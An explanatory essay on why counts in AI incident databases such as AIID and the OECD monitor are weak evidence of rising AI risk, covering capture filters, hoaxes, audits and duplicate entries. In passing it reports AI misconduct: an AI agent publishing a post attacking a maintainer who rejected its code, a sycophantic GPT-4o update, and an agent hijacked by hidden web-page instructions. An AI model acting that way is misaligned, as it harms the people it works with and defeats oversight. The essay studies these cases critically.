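# Whether AI incident databases can show trends in risk

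## What AI incident databases record and what a count contains

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which someone says that an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The cases range from robotaxi collisions and cloned-voice scams to court filings with invented citations and chatbots that allegedly encouraged a suicide. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the oldest, opened in 2020. Its founders modeled it on accident records in aviation and computer security, and likewise wanted it to help people learn from failures and avoid repeating them.

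People have since also begun to use the totals as evidence on whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a widely quoted figure of 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Every year before 2022 had fewer than 100. The report's other source is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month.

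Readers interpret these numbers differently. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* took them as a sign that AI systems are now present in more places, but they could just as easily be taken as a sign that each system does more damage. There is also strong demand for a clear conclusion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an informal post on the AIID blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and credited it to a "study".

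The 362 are entries, meaning items that a database counts as incidents, whether or not each corresponds to one real event. An incident is one event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. A report is one article, post, court filing or submission that describes an incident, and a single incident may have dozens. According to Abraham and colleagues, AIID held 1,200 entries based on 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, a little over four reports per entry.

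### How an entry gets in

Anyone can send AIID a link. Links wait in a queue until an editor attaches them to an existing entry or opens a new one. Most lead to news articles, though contributors also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors happened to read an article about an incident and passed it on. Some ran keyword alerts, or used language models and machine translation to access the press in other languages.

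The editors check whether a submission describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". One entry from summer 2026 concerns a Tesla driver who reportedly said that driver assistance was on during a fatal crash. Because the rule requires only an allegation, the entry qualified when it was added, even if the driver turns out to have been wrong.

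A few contributors submit most of the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the top seven submitters, one of them the pool of anonymous contributors, had supplied more than 70% of the 657 entries in AIID in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, had supplied 149. In July 2025, when the numbering of entries had just passed 1,150, the AIID leaderboard credited Atherton with 533. Atherton therefore supplied roughly three in four of the entries added over those fourteen months, so a large change in how much this one editor submits would show up in the trend.

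Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the 148 entries that AIID added from May to July 2026 and warns readers against treating clusters among them as a measure of how often harm occurred. For example, reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards in time, and at least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo. Atherton had reported 108 entries for November 2025 to January 2026, so the Kosovo entries make up more than a third of the difference between the two batches.

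Entries also arrive late. In mid-2026 AIID added a wrongful arrest that happened in Maryland in June 2021. For 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days. Because of such delays, the totals for past years keep changing, as Stanford HAI notes under its chart, and the 2025 total of 362 will probably change too. The chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database existed, so its early bars count only incidents found in retrospect, while its recent bars count incidents that people added as they followed the news.

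The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 entries in spring 2026. Its entry numbers, which run only slightly ahead of the count, have since passed 1,780, judging by its *Large language model developers* page.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has no volunteers and hardly any human sorting. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

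1. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. AIM takes the clusters that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) throws out clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify the individual articles in each cluster. Where the articles disagree with the cluster's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
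4. A further model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary. It then compares the new item with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and decides whether to merge them.

Articles that appear more than four days after an event tend to start an entry of their own.

AIM defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm, directly or indirectly, of one of four kinds: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. In spring 2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its 14,530 entries described no actual harm. By early December the listing on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* stood at about 19,533, up from about 18,100 in early October, or some 25 new entries a day.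 The hazards dated 1 December included a warning from Denmark's central bank, a stress test by the rating agency Fitch that had led to no downgrades, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The total of 19,533 includes such hazards, so it is not a count of harmful events. The monthly figure of 435 in the AI Index excludes hazards.

Until November 2024 the OECD sorted AIM's articles with older machine-learning techniques. It now uses language models and is reprocessing the earlier articles with them, but until that work is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 combines results from two methods. The OECD also does not check whether the articles are true. On AIM's front page it calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description, and adds that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news even though they get more attention.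 The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore takes the sensible approach of using shares of coverage, split over 14 themes, to describe which themes are growing or shrinking relative to the others.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. On 5 May 2024 it had 905 entries and AIID had 657, partly because AIAAIC includes controversies as well as harms. Its 2024 entries include Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train an image generator, and scientific journals that printed papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene doubted that items like these would count as incidents under other definitions. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so harms that nobody publicised don't meet its definition and don't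 appear in the database. Narrower collections also depend on public reports, including the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for AI systems that act against their users' wishes.

These collections are not independent of one another. AIAAIC was one of AIID's seven largest submitters in 2024, with 25 entries, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping news sources. Stanford HAI points out that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase", but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate.

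### What an event must pass to be recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters. One of their examples illustrates the filters with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

- **Detection.** Someone has to be able to notice the harm. A rejected applicant sees one refusal and no pattern.
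- **Attribution.** Someone has to recognise it as a failure of an AI system, when the letter from the bank may not mention one.
- **Recording.** Someone has to write it down, and the record has to survive.
- **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach a person who will report it. The bank has every reason to keep quiet.
- **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it ran only in a regional paper in another language.
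- **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

In their account, no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the bank eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the problem. By contrast, a chatbot response that shocks an American user passes all six filters within days if a screenshot goes viral and the company publicly apologizes. So would a fatal robotaxi crash, which a regulator will investigate anyway. The databases are therefore much better at recording sudden, dramatic harm to people who can draw attention to it than slow harm to people who can't. Few laws yet require anyone to report either kind of harm.

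The chance that a real incident ends up in the database is its capture probability. An event has to pass every filter in turn, so the pass rates multiply, and small changes in them can add up to a large change in the number of entries. Nobody has measured the real rates, but as an illustration, if 70% of events get through each of the six filters, about 12% end up as entries. If each pass rate rose to 77%, a change that nobody would notice at any single filter, about 21% would. The database would grow by three quarters even if the only change was that people had become a little more alert or a little better at recognising AI.

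### What drug regulators tell users of their own reports

Medicine has worked with this kind of data for decades. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after a drug reaches the market. Much of this data comes from spontaneous reports, which people choose to make, rather than from systematic measurement by researchers. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children. The United States has the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for medicines and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for vaccines. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, but patients and doctors can usually choose whether to report.

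The agencies that run these systems have long warned users about the data's limits, and the warnings apply almost unchanged to AI incident data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells users of FAERS that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event, that the agency does not hear of every event, and that the same event can appear more than once. It concludes that FAERS data cannot show how often a side effect occurs in the population. The guidance for VAERS adds that anyone can submit a report, that some reports are incomplete, wrong or coincidental, and that the number of reports alone cannot show how frequent or severe a problem is. The British regulator cautions against ranking medicines by their Yellow Card totals, because those totals also depend on how many people take a medicine and how much publicity it has had.

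Regulators still run these systems because they are useful for finding signals. A signal is a pattern in reports that justifies an investigation without proving cause or frequency. For example, if a dozen doctors independently report the same rare liver failure after the same new drug, regulators have reason to investigate even if they don't know the true rate.

AI incident databases have two disadvantages compared with FAERS. A report to FAERS often comes from the patient or a doctor who saw the patient, while an AIID entry usually depends on a journalist choosing to cover the incident and a contributor then choosing to submit the story. Drug regulators can also consult sales or prescription figures to see how many people took a medicine, but most AI systems have no comparable public figures. Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the FDA, that incident databases cannot measure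 risk without information on how widespread the systems are and what share of incidents is reported.

### The arithmetic of a count

One equation puts these influences in one place:

**entries = exposure × harm rate × capture probability × entries per recorded event + false entries**

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, measured in conversations, users, miles driven or another unit that suits the system. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, so exposure multiplied by the harm rate gives the number of harmful events that took place. Multiplying that number by the capture probability, which is the chance that the database records a given event, gives the expected number of recorded events.

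Ideally, a database would have one entry per recorded event. Duplicate entries for the same event raise the average above one, and lumping several events into one entry lowers it. AIID has a single entry for Discord's reported wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, but separate entries for two Florida scams in which someone used an AI-generated picture of a missing dog to get money from its owners. Both decisions are defensible, but if a database makes such decisions differently from one year to the next, its count will show a trend that comes only from editorial choices.

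False entries are those with no single real event behind them. Some come from reports of events that did not happen or in which AI did not play the part claimed. Others come from composite stories, which describe a pattern, a statistic or a possible danger that the database records as one event.

This table applies the equation to invented numbers for an imaginary AI product. The first two columns cover two years, and the last column shows an alternative second year.

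| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, other history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 100 million | 300 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded events | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Entries per recorded event | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| False entries | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| **Entries in the database** | **14** | **54** | **54** |

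In one history, the count rises from 14 in Year 1 to 54 in Year 2 even though the product becomes twice as safe per use. The count rises because use tripled, the public got better at spotting and reporting such harm, news coverage led to several entries for single events, and the database wrongly included more stories. In the other history, the counts are the same but the product becomes twice as dangerous. A reader who has only the two counts cannot tell which history occurred.

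The table also separates the number of harmful events from their rate, which trend claims tend to conflate. A claim such as "AI is becoming more dangerous" could refer to either. In Year 2, harmful events rise from 100 to 150 while the rate halves. Someone who staffs a crisis line should plan for 50% more cases despite the lower rate. Someone deciding whether the new version of the product improves on the old one should look at the rate.

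Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some events several times probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This holds in the example, where the counts of 14 and 54 are below the true totals of 100 and 150. But the gap between the count and the true total can change from year to year, so two valid lower bounds are not enough to establish a trend.

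The equation is a simplification because it treats the capture probability as one number, when it varies widely between kinds of harm because of the filters. If a product's failures shift from quiet to spectacular, the average capture probability rises even if nobody changes their reporting habits.

Still, it gives an order for correcting the distortions. The recorded count rises from 14 to 54, a factor of 3.9. Removing the false entries leaves a rise from 12 to 45, a factor of 3.75. Merging the duplicates leaves a rise from 10 events to 30, a factor of 3. Correcting for the probability of capture gives a rise from 100 events to 150, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by exposure gives a factor of 0.5, a fall by half. A careful reader can do much of the first two steps with the entries and the reports behind them. The capture probability is harder to estimate, and the exposure has to come from another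 source.

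## Checking whether a reported incident happened

In the invented example above, the database held 2 false entries in Year 1 and 9 in Year 2. Real databases contain false entries too, but nobody marks them, so anyone who relies on a count has to estimate how many there are. Deleting every story that fact-checkers have debunked would remove some real incidents, because people use the word "hoax" for at least five different situations.

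### Five situations that people call a hoax

Some reported events are made up. In early January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, who claimed to be a software engineer at a large food-delivery company, accused the employer of rigging its app against customers and drivers, partly with an algorithm that estimated how desperate each driver was for work. Hundreds of thousands of people engaged with the post, and some news outlets treated it as credible, according to Jones (2026), *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*. When the journalist Casey Newton contacted the poster to verify the story, he received a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and some internal documents, all generated by AI, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports that DoorDash publicly denied the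 allegations, although the post had named no company. An early article about the post, submitted to the AIID in good faith, could have met the database's rule, which requires only an allegation. Any count of harm should exclude an entry for the supposed algorithm.

A doctored screenshot is harder to catch, because the system in the picture exists and often makes similar mistakes. In May 2024, just after Google began to show AI-written summaries above its US search results, users shared pictures of absurd answers. Some were genuine, including the advice to put glue on pizza, but others were fake. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that the summaries with dangerous advice on depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. Google had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could hardly check, because the same search can give a different summary an hour later.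 The fakes barely affect a database's count if it has one entry for the whole episode, but if it has one per screenshot, some of its entries are false.

Other stories begin as a test or thought experiment and are retold as real events. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulation in which an AI-powered drone "killed" its operator. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the story spread widely online, and on 2 June the society wrote in a notice on its website that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run it.

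A similar mix-up reached the OECD's monitor, AIM. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands money). Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out an entire attack by themselves (NYU Tandon, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*). During routine testing they had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET published a correction on 3 September but maintained that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware, although nobody had used it to attack anyone.

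Under its own definitions, AIM correctly lists PromptLock as a hazard, but only by a narrow margin. The entry, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), groups five articles. AIM's model labelled three of them as hazards and two as incidents with real victims, and both incident-labelled articles appeared after ESET's correction. AIM gives an entry the most common label among its articles, so one more wrong label would have led it to list a harmless prototype as an incident.

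A reported incident can also be real while AI's part in it is unproven, as when lawyers cite nonexistent cases. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted this and could not explain how the cases got there, but said she had not used generative AI for that section. The court removed the citations and referred her for possible discipline without deciding where they had come from. A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 failures of language models and listed generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's published criteria exclude judgments that leave the origin of the citations open.

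Axis Intelligence describes a screening process in which a model must support its decision with an exact quotation from the document. This guards against invented quotations, but an accurate quotation may still not support the label attached to it. Newsroom America could not establish whether a model, a software rule or an editor had admitted the case.

Dropping such cases whenever the accused person denies using AI would also be a mistake. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court from March 2026, the opposing side attributed a brief full of nonexistent citations to AI. The lawyer who filed the brief first denied this and later admitted it in an affidavit, according to Divorce.law, a legal website that cites a local television report. It is sensible to record AI's role in *State v. Smith* as unproven and count the case separately.

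Proving that AI contributed to an incident usually takes records that the public never sees. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web or running code. The list includes logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the cause may be hidden instructions on a web page that hijacked the agent, the developer's failure to filter its inputs, or both. A news article about the leak will seldom show which. Current databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Even developers can be unsure of the cause. When an update in April 2025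 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused it.

Finally, some hoaxes are themselves incidents, because someone used AI to make them. In late 2025 millions of people came across a story about Eric Langford, a fictional Boy Scout who vanished in New York in 1989 and reappeared in 2001. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1330* records how a YouTube channel started the story and how others turned it into TikTok videos and AI-written blog posts. A filter that removed everything fact-checkers had rated false would also remove this entry, because two of its three reports are fact-checks, by Snopes and Newsweek. But the incident it records is that someone used AI to mislead people, which probably happened, although AIID says only "purportedly AI-generated". The food-delivery post might qualify for an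 entry on the same grounds.

AIM's models handle this distinction inconsistently. OECD's entry *AI-Generated Fake News Causes Public Panic and Police Action in China* covers invented accidents, such as a capsized cruise ship on the Yangtze, and is based on 21 articles from July and August 2025. The model labelled 12 of them as incidents because the fake news had alarmed the public and disturbed social order. It labelled the other 9 as "complementary information", AIM's category for background. For several of these, its stated reason was that the accident had not happened, so nobody had been harmed. Two articles about the same rumour, that vehicles had gone missing in Shanxi province and ten people had died, received different labels. The entry was classed as an incident because most of the articles had that label.

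These cases suggest that a checker should first write down what the entry claims AI did and whom it harmed, and then look for evidence of that claim, even if other parts of the story are false.

### How vaccine regulators check reports

In the 2000s James Laidler, an American anaesthesiologist, tested how VAERS, the US system for reports about vaccines, handled absurd submissions by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report. A staff member later noticed it and phoned him, and Laidler agreed that VAERS could delete it.

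VAERS accepts nearly every report on purpose, since rejecting strange reports might also mean rejecting an early signal. This story therefore doesn't show that VAERS is worthless, as people often claim. Staff check reports afterwards, and for serious ones they contact hospitals and doctors to obtain medical records. Newton did much the same by writing to the Reddit poster and examining what the poster sent back. An AI incident database could ask people who submit a screenshot for a link to the full conversation, the date and the product version, and a failure to answer would also be worth recording.

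The staff then compare the records with a case definition, a written list of criteria for deciding whether an event counts, whatever the reporter called it. Many of the definitions used for vaccines come from the Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine-safety experts. Its definition of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, requires sudden onset, rapid progression and symptoms in at least two body systems, such as the skin and the lungs. The definition has levels of diagnostic certainty, so staff can count a thinly documented case without treating it as equal to a well-documented one.

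Two reviews of reports about Covid-19 vaccines show how much difference checking can make. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified 175 VAERS reports of possible severe allergic reactions to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the first ten days of vaccination in December 2020. After review, 21 (12%) were classified as anaphylaxis, 86 as milder allergic reactions and 61 as not allergic, while 7 remained under investigation. Matthew Oster and colleagues later reviewed 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from December 2020 to August 2021. They found that 1,626 (82%) met the CDC's definition, 208 did not, and 157 needed more information.

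The gap between 12% and 82% probably arose because reviewers used broad criteria to pick the 175 from people who felt unwell shortly after an injection, while most of the myocarditis reports came with a diagnosis already based on hospital tests. The confirmed share therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm and on how the reports were gathered. A share measured for invented court citations can't be applied to deepfake scams, and last year's share may no longer hold this year.

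A case definition for invented court citations could require that the filing cite a case that does not exist, and that its author admitted using AI or left records that show it. *Prososki v. Regan* would meet both criteria, and *State v. Smith* would meet only the first. The definition could also include a lower level of certainty for indirect evidence, such as a chatbot's stock phrases left in the text.

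Meeting a case definition for myocarditis establishes that the patient had it, but not that the vaccine caused it, because some people develop myocarditis every year without any vaccine. Drug regulators grade individual reports by how likely it is that the drug caused the event. The widely used scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two more categories for reports that lack the necessary information. An assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the event, whether the symptoms ended when the patient stopped taking the drug, and sometimes whether they returned when the patient started again.

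For AI, the equivalent of starting the drug again is giving the same model the same input and seeing whether it does the same thing. The result is weaker evidence, because a model's answers vary between attempts and companies often withdraw or change the version in question. The question about other explanations carries over better. Lawyers miscopied and misremembered citations long before chatbots existed, so AI's role in *State v. Smith* is "possible" at most. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the affidavit made AI's role close to "certain".

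### Grading the evidence in AI hacking cases

At least one AI collection already grades its entries in this way. *AI Hacking Incidents* is a website that gathers published accounts of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks and gave each one of three grades:

- **Confirmed.** The company that provides the AI model, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or a recording.
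- **Strong.** A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as comments in the code that look machine-written.
- **Suspected.** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or rests on the attacker's own word.

The yearly totals rise steeply, from 5 attacks in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. One possible explanation is that people have become quicker to suspect AI, so that weak cases have swelled the total. The grades allow a test of this. The site's monthly record gives a grade for each attack, and counting those for 2023 and 2024, then subtracting them from the overall totals, gives this breakdown:

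| | Confirmed | Strong | Suspected | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| January 2025 to 17 November 2026 | 131 | 99 | 27 | 257 |
| **Total** | **146** | **110** | **33** | **289** |

Confirmed attacks made up 52% of the total in 2024 and 51% since then. The last row of dates covers 22 and a half months, so there have been about 137 attacks a year since January 2025, 70 of them confirmed. Both figures are about five times those for 2024, so an increase in doubtful reports does not explain the rise.

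The totals do not directly show how the 131 confirmed attacks divide between 2025 and 2026. An even split would require the confirmed share to have fallen from about 82% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. In January and February 2025, 6 of 14 attacks (43%) were confirmed. If the share stayed near 43% for the rest of 2025, that year had about 34 confirmed attacks, which leaves about 97 for 2026 so far. Fourteen attacks are a small basis for an estimate, but it is much more likely that confirmed attacks rose further in 2026 than that they stayed level.

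A grade can show that a case is real, but not whether a rise in cases means that more occurred or that more came to light. Five of the 14 confirmed attacks from 2024 date from February, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly described how five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. If the companies had not published this, 2024 would have had 9 confirmed cases. Counting only confirmed cases makes the total depend more heavily on the few companies that can confirm them.

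The site also counts independent publishers. Only 57 of the 289 attacks, or 20%, have two or more. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database, so for those the site relies on another collection. Dropping every attack with a single source would be a poor rule here. When an AI company finds an attack in its own usage records, nobody else has those records, and one source with first-hand evidence is better than several that copied a press release.

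### Correcting a count with a random audit

Most databases have no grades, and checking thousands of entries by hand would take too long, but checking a random sample is usually enough. Suppose a database grows from 100 entries in one year to 200 in the next, and a check finds that 90% of the first year's entries are real incidents but only 60% of the second year's. Multiplying each count by its confirmed share gives 90 incidents in the first year and 120 in the second, an increase of a third. If the second year's share had been below 45%, confirmed incidents would have fallen.

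The sample has to be random within each year. Famous cases, which journalists have already examined, are a bad sample, and so are entries that someone has complained about. The reviewers should apply one written definition to both years and, where possible, not know which year an entry comes from, since a reviewer who expects more hoaxes in recent entries will tend to find them. It also helps if two people judge each entry separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently reviewed reports from AIID and the researchers tested whether eight language models classified them the same way. An audit for false entries has to go beyond the reports, to the court file, the company's statement or the person who was harmed, because a model can correctly classify an invented story.

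Auditing a random sample of entries gives only an estimate of the share that are real. If the audit finds that a share *p* of *n* entries are real, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the true share will usually lie within about two standard errors of *p*. If an audit of 100 entries finds that 60% are real, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. If it finds that 90% are real, the standard error is 3 points and the range is about 84% to 96%.

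These errors combine when someone compares two years. Suppose a large database grows from 10,000 entries to 20,000, and audits put the confirmed share at 90% in the first year and 60% in the second. The best estimate is that incidents rose 33%, from 9,000 to 12,000. The table gives the range within which the true change would lie about 95% of the time.

| Entries audited in each year | Likely range of the true change |
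|---|---|
| 25 | from a fall of 6% to a rise of 88% |
| 100 | from a rise of 12% to a rise of 58% |
| 400 | from a rise of 22% to a rise of 45% |

An audit of 25 entries a year is too small to establish that incidents rose. With 100 a year, it is fairly certain that they rose, but by much less than the doubling in the database. Going from 100 to 400 entries halves the width of the uncertainty range but takes four times as much work. The size of the database hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it, so auditing AIM's 19,533 entries would take no more work than auditing a collection a tenth as big. In a year with only 100 entries, it makes sense to check all of them.

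### What strict checks throw away

An audit will also turn up entries that nobody can confirm or refute. In the example with 100 and 200 entries, the reviewers might find 90 real incidents, 2 false ones and 8 they can't decide in the first year, and 120 real, 20 false and 60 undecided in the second. If the analyst keeps only the confirmed cases, incidents rise by 33%. If all the undecided cases were real, the rise would be 84%, from 98 to 180. The lowest and highest figures come from treating the undecided cases differently in the two years. The rise would be 22% if all of them were real in the first year and none in the second, and 100% in the reverse case. With so many cases open, an honest result is a range, which more evidence about those 60 entries would narrow but a larger sample would not.

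Strict checks distort a trend only when the share of real incidents that can pass them changes. Suppose that real incidents rise from 200 to 300. If half of them leave enough evidence to pass in both years, the confirmed count rises from 100 to 150. Both counts are too low, but the growth of 50% is correct. If the share drops from 50% to 40%, the confirmed count rises only from 100 to 120, and the growth looks like 20%.

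One likely reason for such a change is a shift in the kind of harm. A robotaxi collision leaves a police report and video, but when a chatbot encourages someone's delusion over several months, the only record may be a private conversation that the family might never find and the company need not release. If harms of this kind grow faster than collisions, a strict check will hide much of the growth. Deleting the weakly documented cases would also remove early signs of new dangers. It is better to keep every entry and grade its evidence, as *AI Hacking Incidents* does, so that someone looking for a new danger can use all 289 attacks and someone measuring a trend can use the 146.

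The other reason is that evidence often arrives months after the first report. The lawyer in *Prososki v. Regan* first denied using AI and later admitted it, and 157 of the myocarditis reports were still waiting for information when Oster and colleagues published. The most recent year in a database will therefore tend to have the lowest confirmed share because investigators have had the least time, and the confirmed count will seem to level off at the end of every chart. An auditor can avoid this by judging all entries at the same age, for example with only the evidence available twelve months after each one was added, though the trend will then always end a year before the present.

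## Counting each event once

Even if an audit confirms every entry in a database, the total can still be too high because two entries may describe the same event. Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as one event, and a chain of events from February 2026 shows how much the total depends on that decision.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of bias and gatekeeping. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the episode with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never said. The site retracted the article in an *Editor's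 Note* (2026), blamed an AI tool for the quotations and apologised. It later fired the reporter, Benj Edwards, who said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has two entries for this chain of events. *Incident 1373* covers the agent's blog post and has six reports. *Incident 1392* covers the invented quotations and has five, one of them about the firing. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has an entry for the firing itself, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), dated 3 March. The entry's stated reason for calling the firing an incident is the harm done by the quotations, which Ars Technica had published in February.

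So the chain could count as one, two or three events. Two seems right for a count of all AI harms, since different AI systems caused different harms on different days. A count of attacks by AI agents should include only the blog post, and a count of invented quotations in the press should include only the article. The firing probably should not count as a third incident for any purpose, because no AI system did anything new in March.

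### Campaigns, repeated failures and harm to whole societies

AIID's editors regularly face harder cases. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 entries and described the kinds that are difficult to treat as a single event.

One difficulty is harm with no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts of the system were first used, or when the harm ended for children the state had taken into care. AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, but an entry for each family would also be defensible. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. Some AIID entries cover a long-running Russian campaign as a whole, while another covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska,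 the wife of Ukraine's president. Journalists often merge several episodes into one story, leaving the editors without the details needed to separate them.

The same failure can also happen many times, as when a chatbot with millions of users gives thousands of them similar false answers. The AI Incident Database (AIID) calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident, and files it under the first entry. Where the editors apply this rule, the total counts the different failures that have come to light, so it doesn't rise when a known failure becomes ten times as common. But they don't treat every repeated failure as a variant. Crashes of the same car model have separate entries, and one further entry covers a government investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla accidents.

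Some harms affect a society but have no identifiable victims. In one AIID entry, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with other incidents.

An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by writing down the unit before counting and keeping separate totals for events and people harmed. The Dutch scandal would add one to the first total and thousands to the second. A total that mixes events and people is meaningless, as in a count of chatbot harms discussed below.

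### How AIM turns one event into several entries

The OECD chose AIM's four-day window to cover the peak of media attention, but serious cases return to the news for months or years.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* is AIID's entry for the case, and it carries the date of his death. AIM has at least three entries:

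- OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from August 2025, when his parents went to court.
- *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) dates from November, when OpenAI denied responsibility.
- *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) dates from April 2026, when his mother was campaigning for a state law.

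Sorting these entries by date gives two deaths in 2025 and one in 2026. AIM's grouping had separated articles that belonged together and put an unrelated article about Christmas advertising in the November entry.

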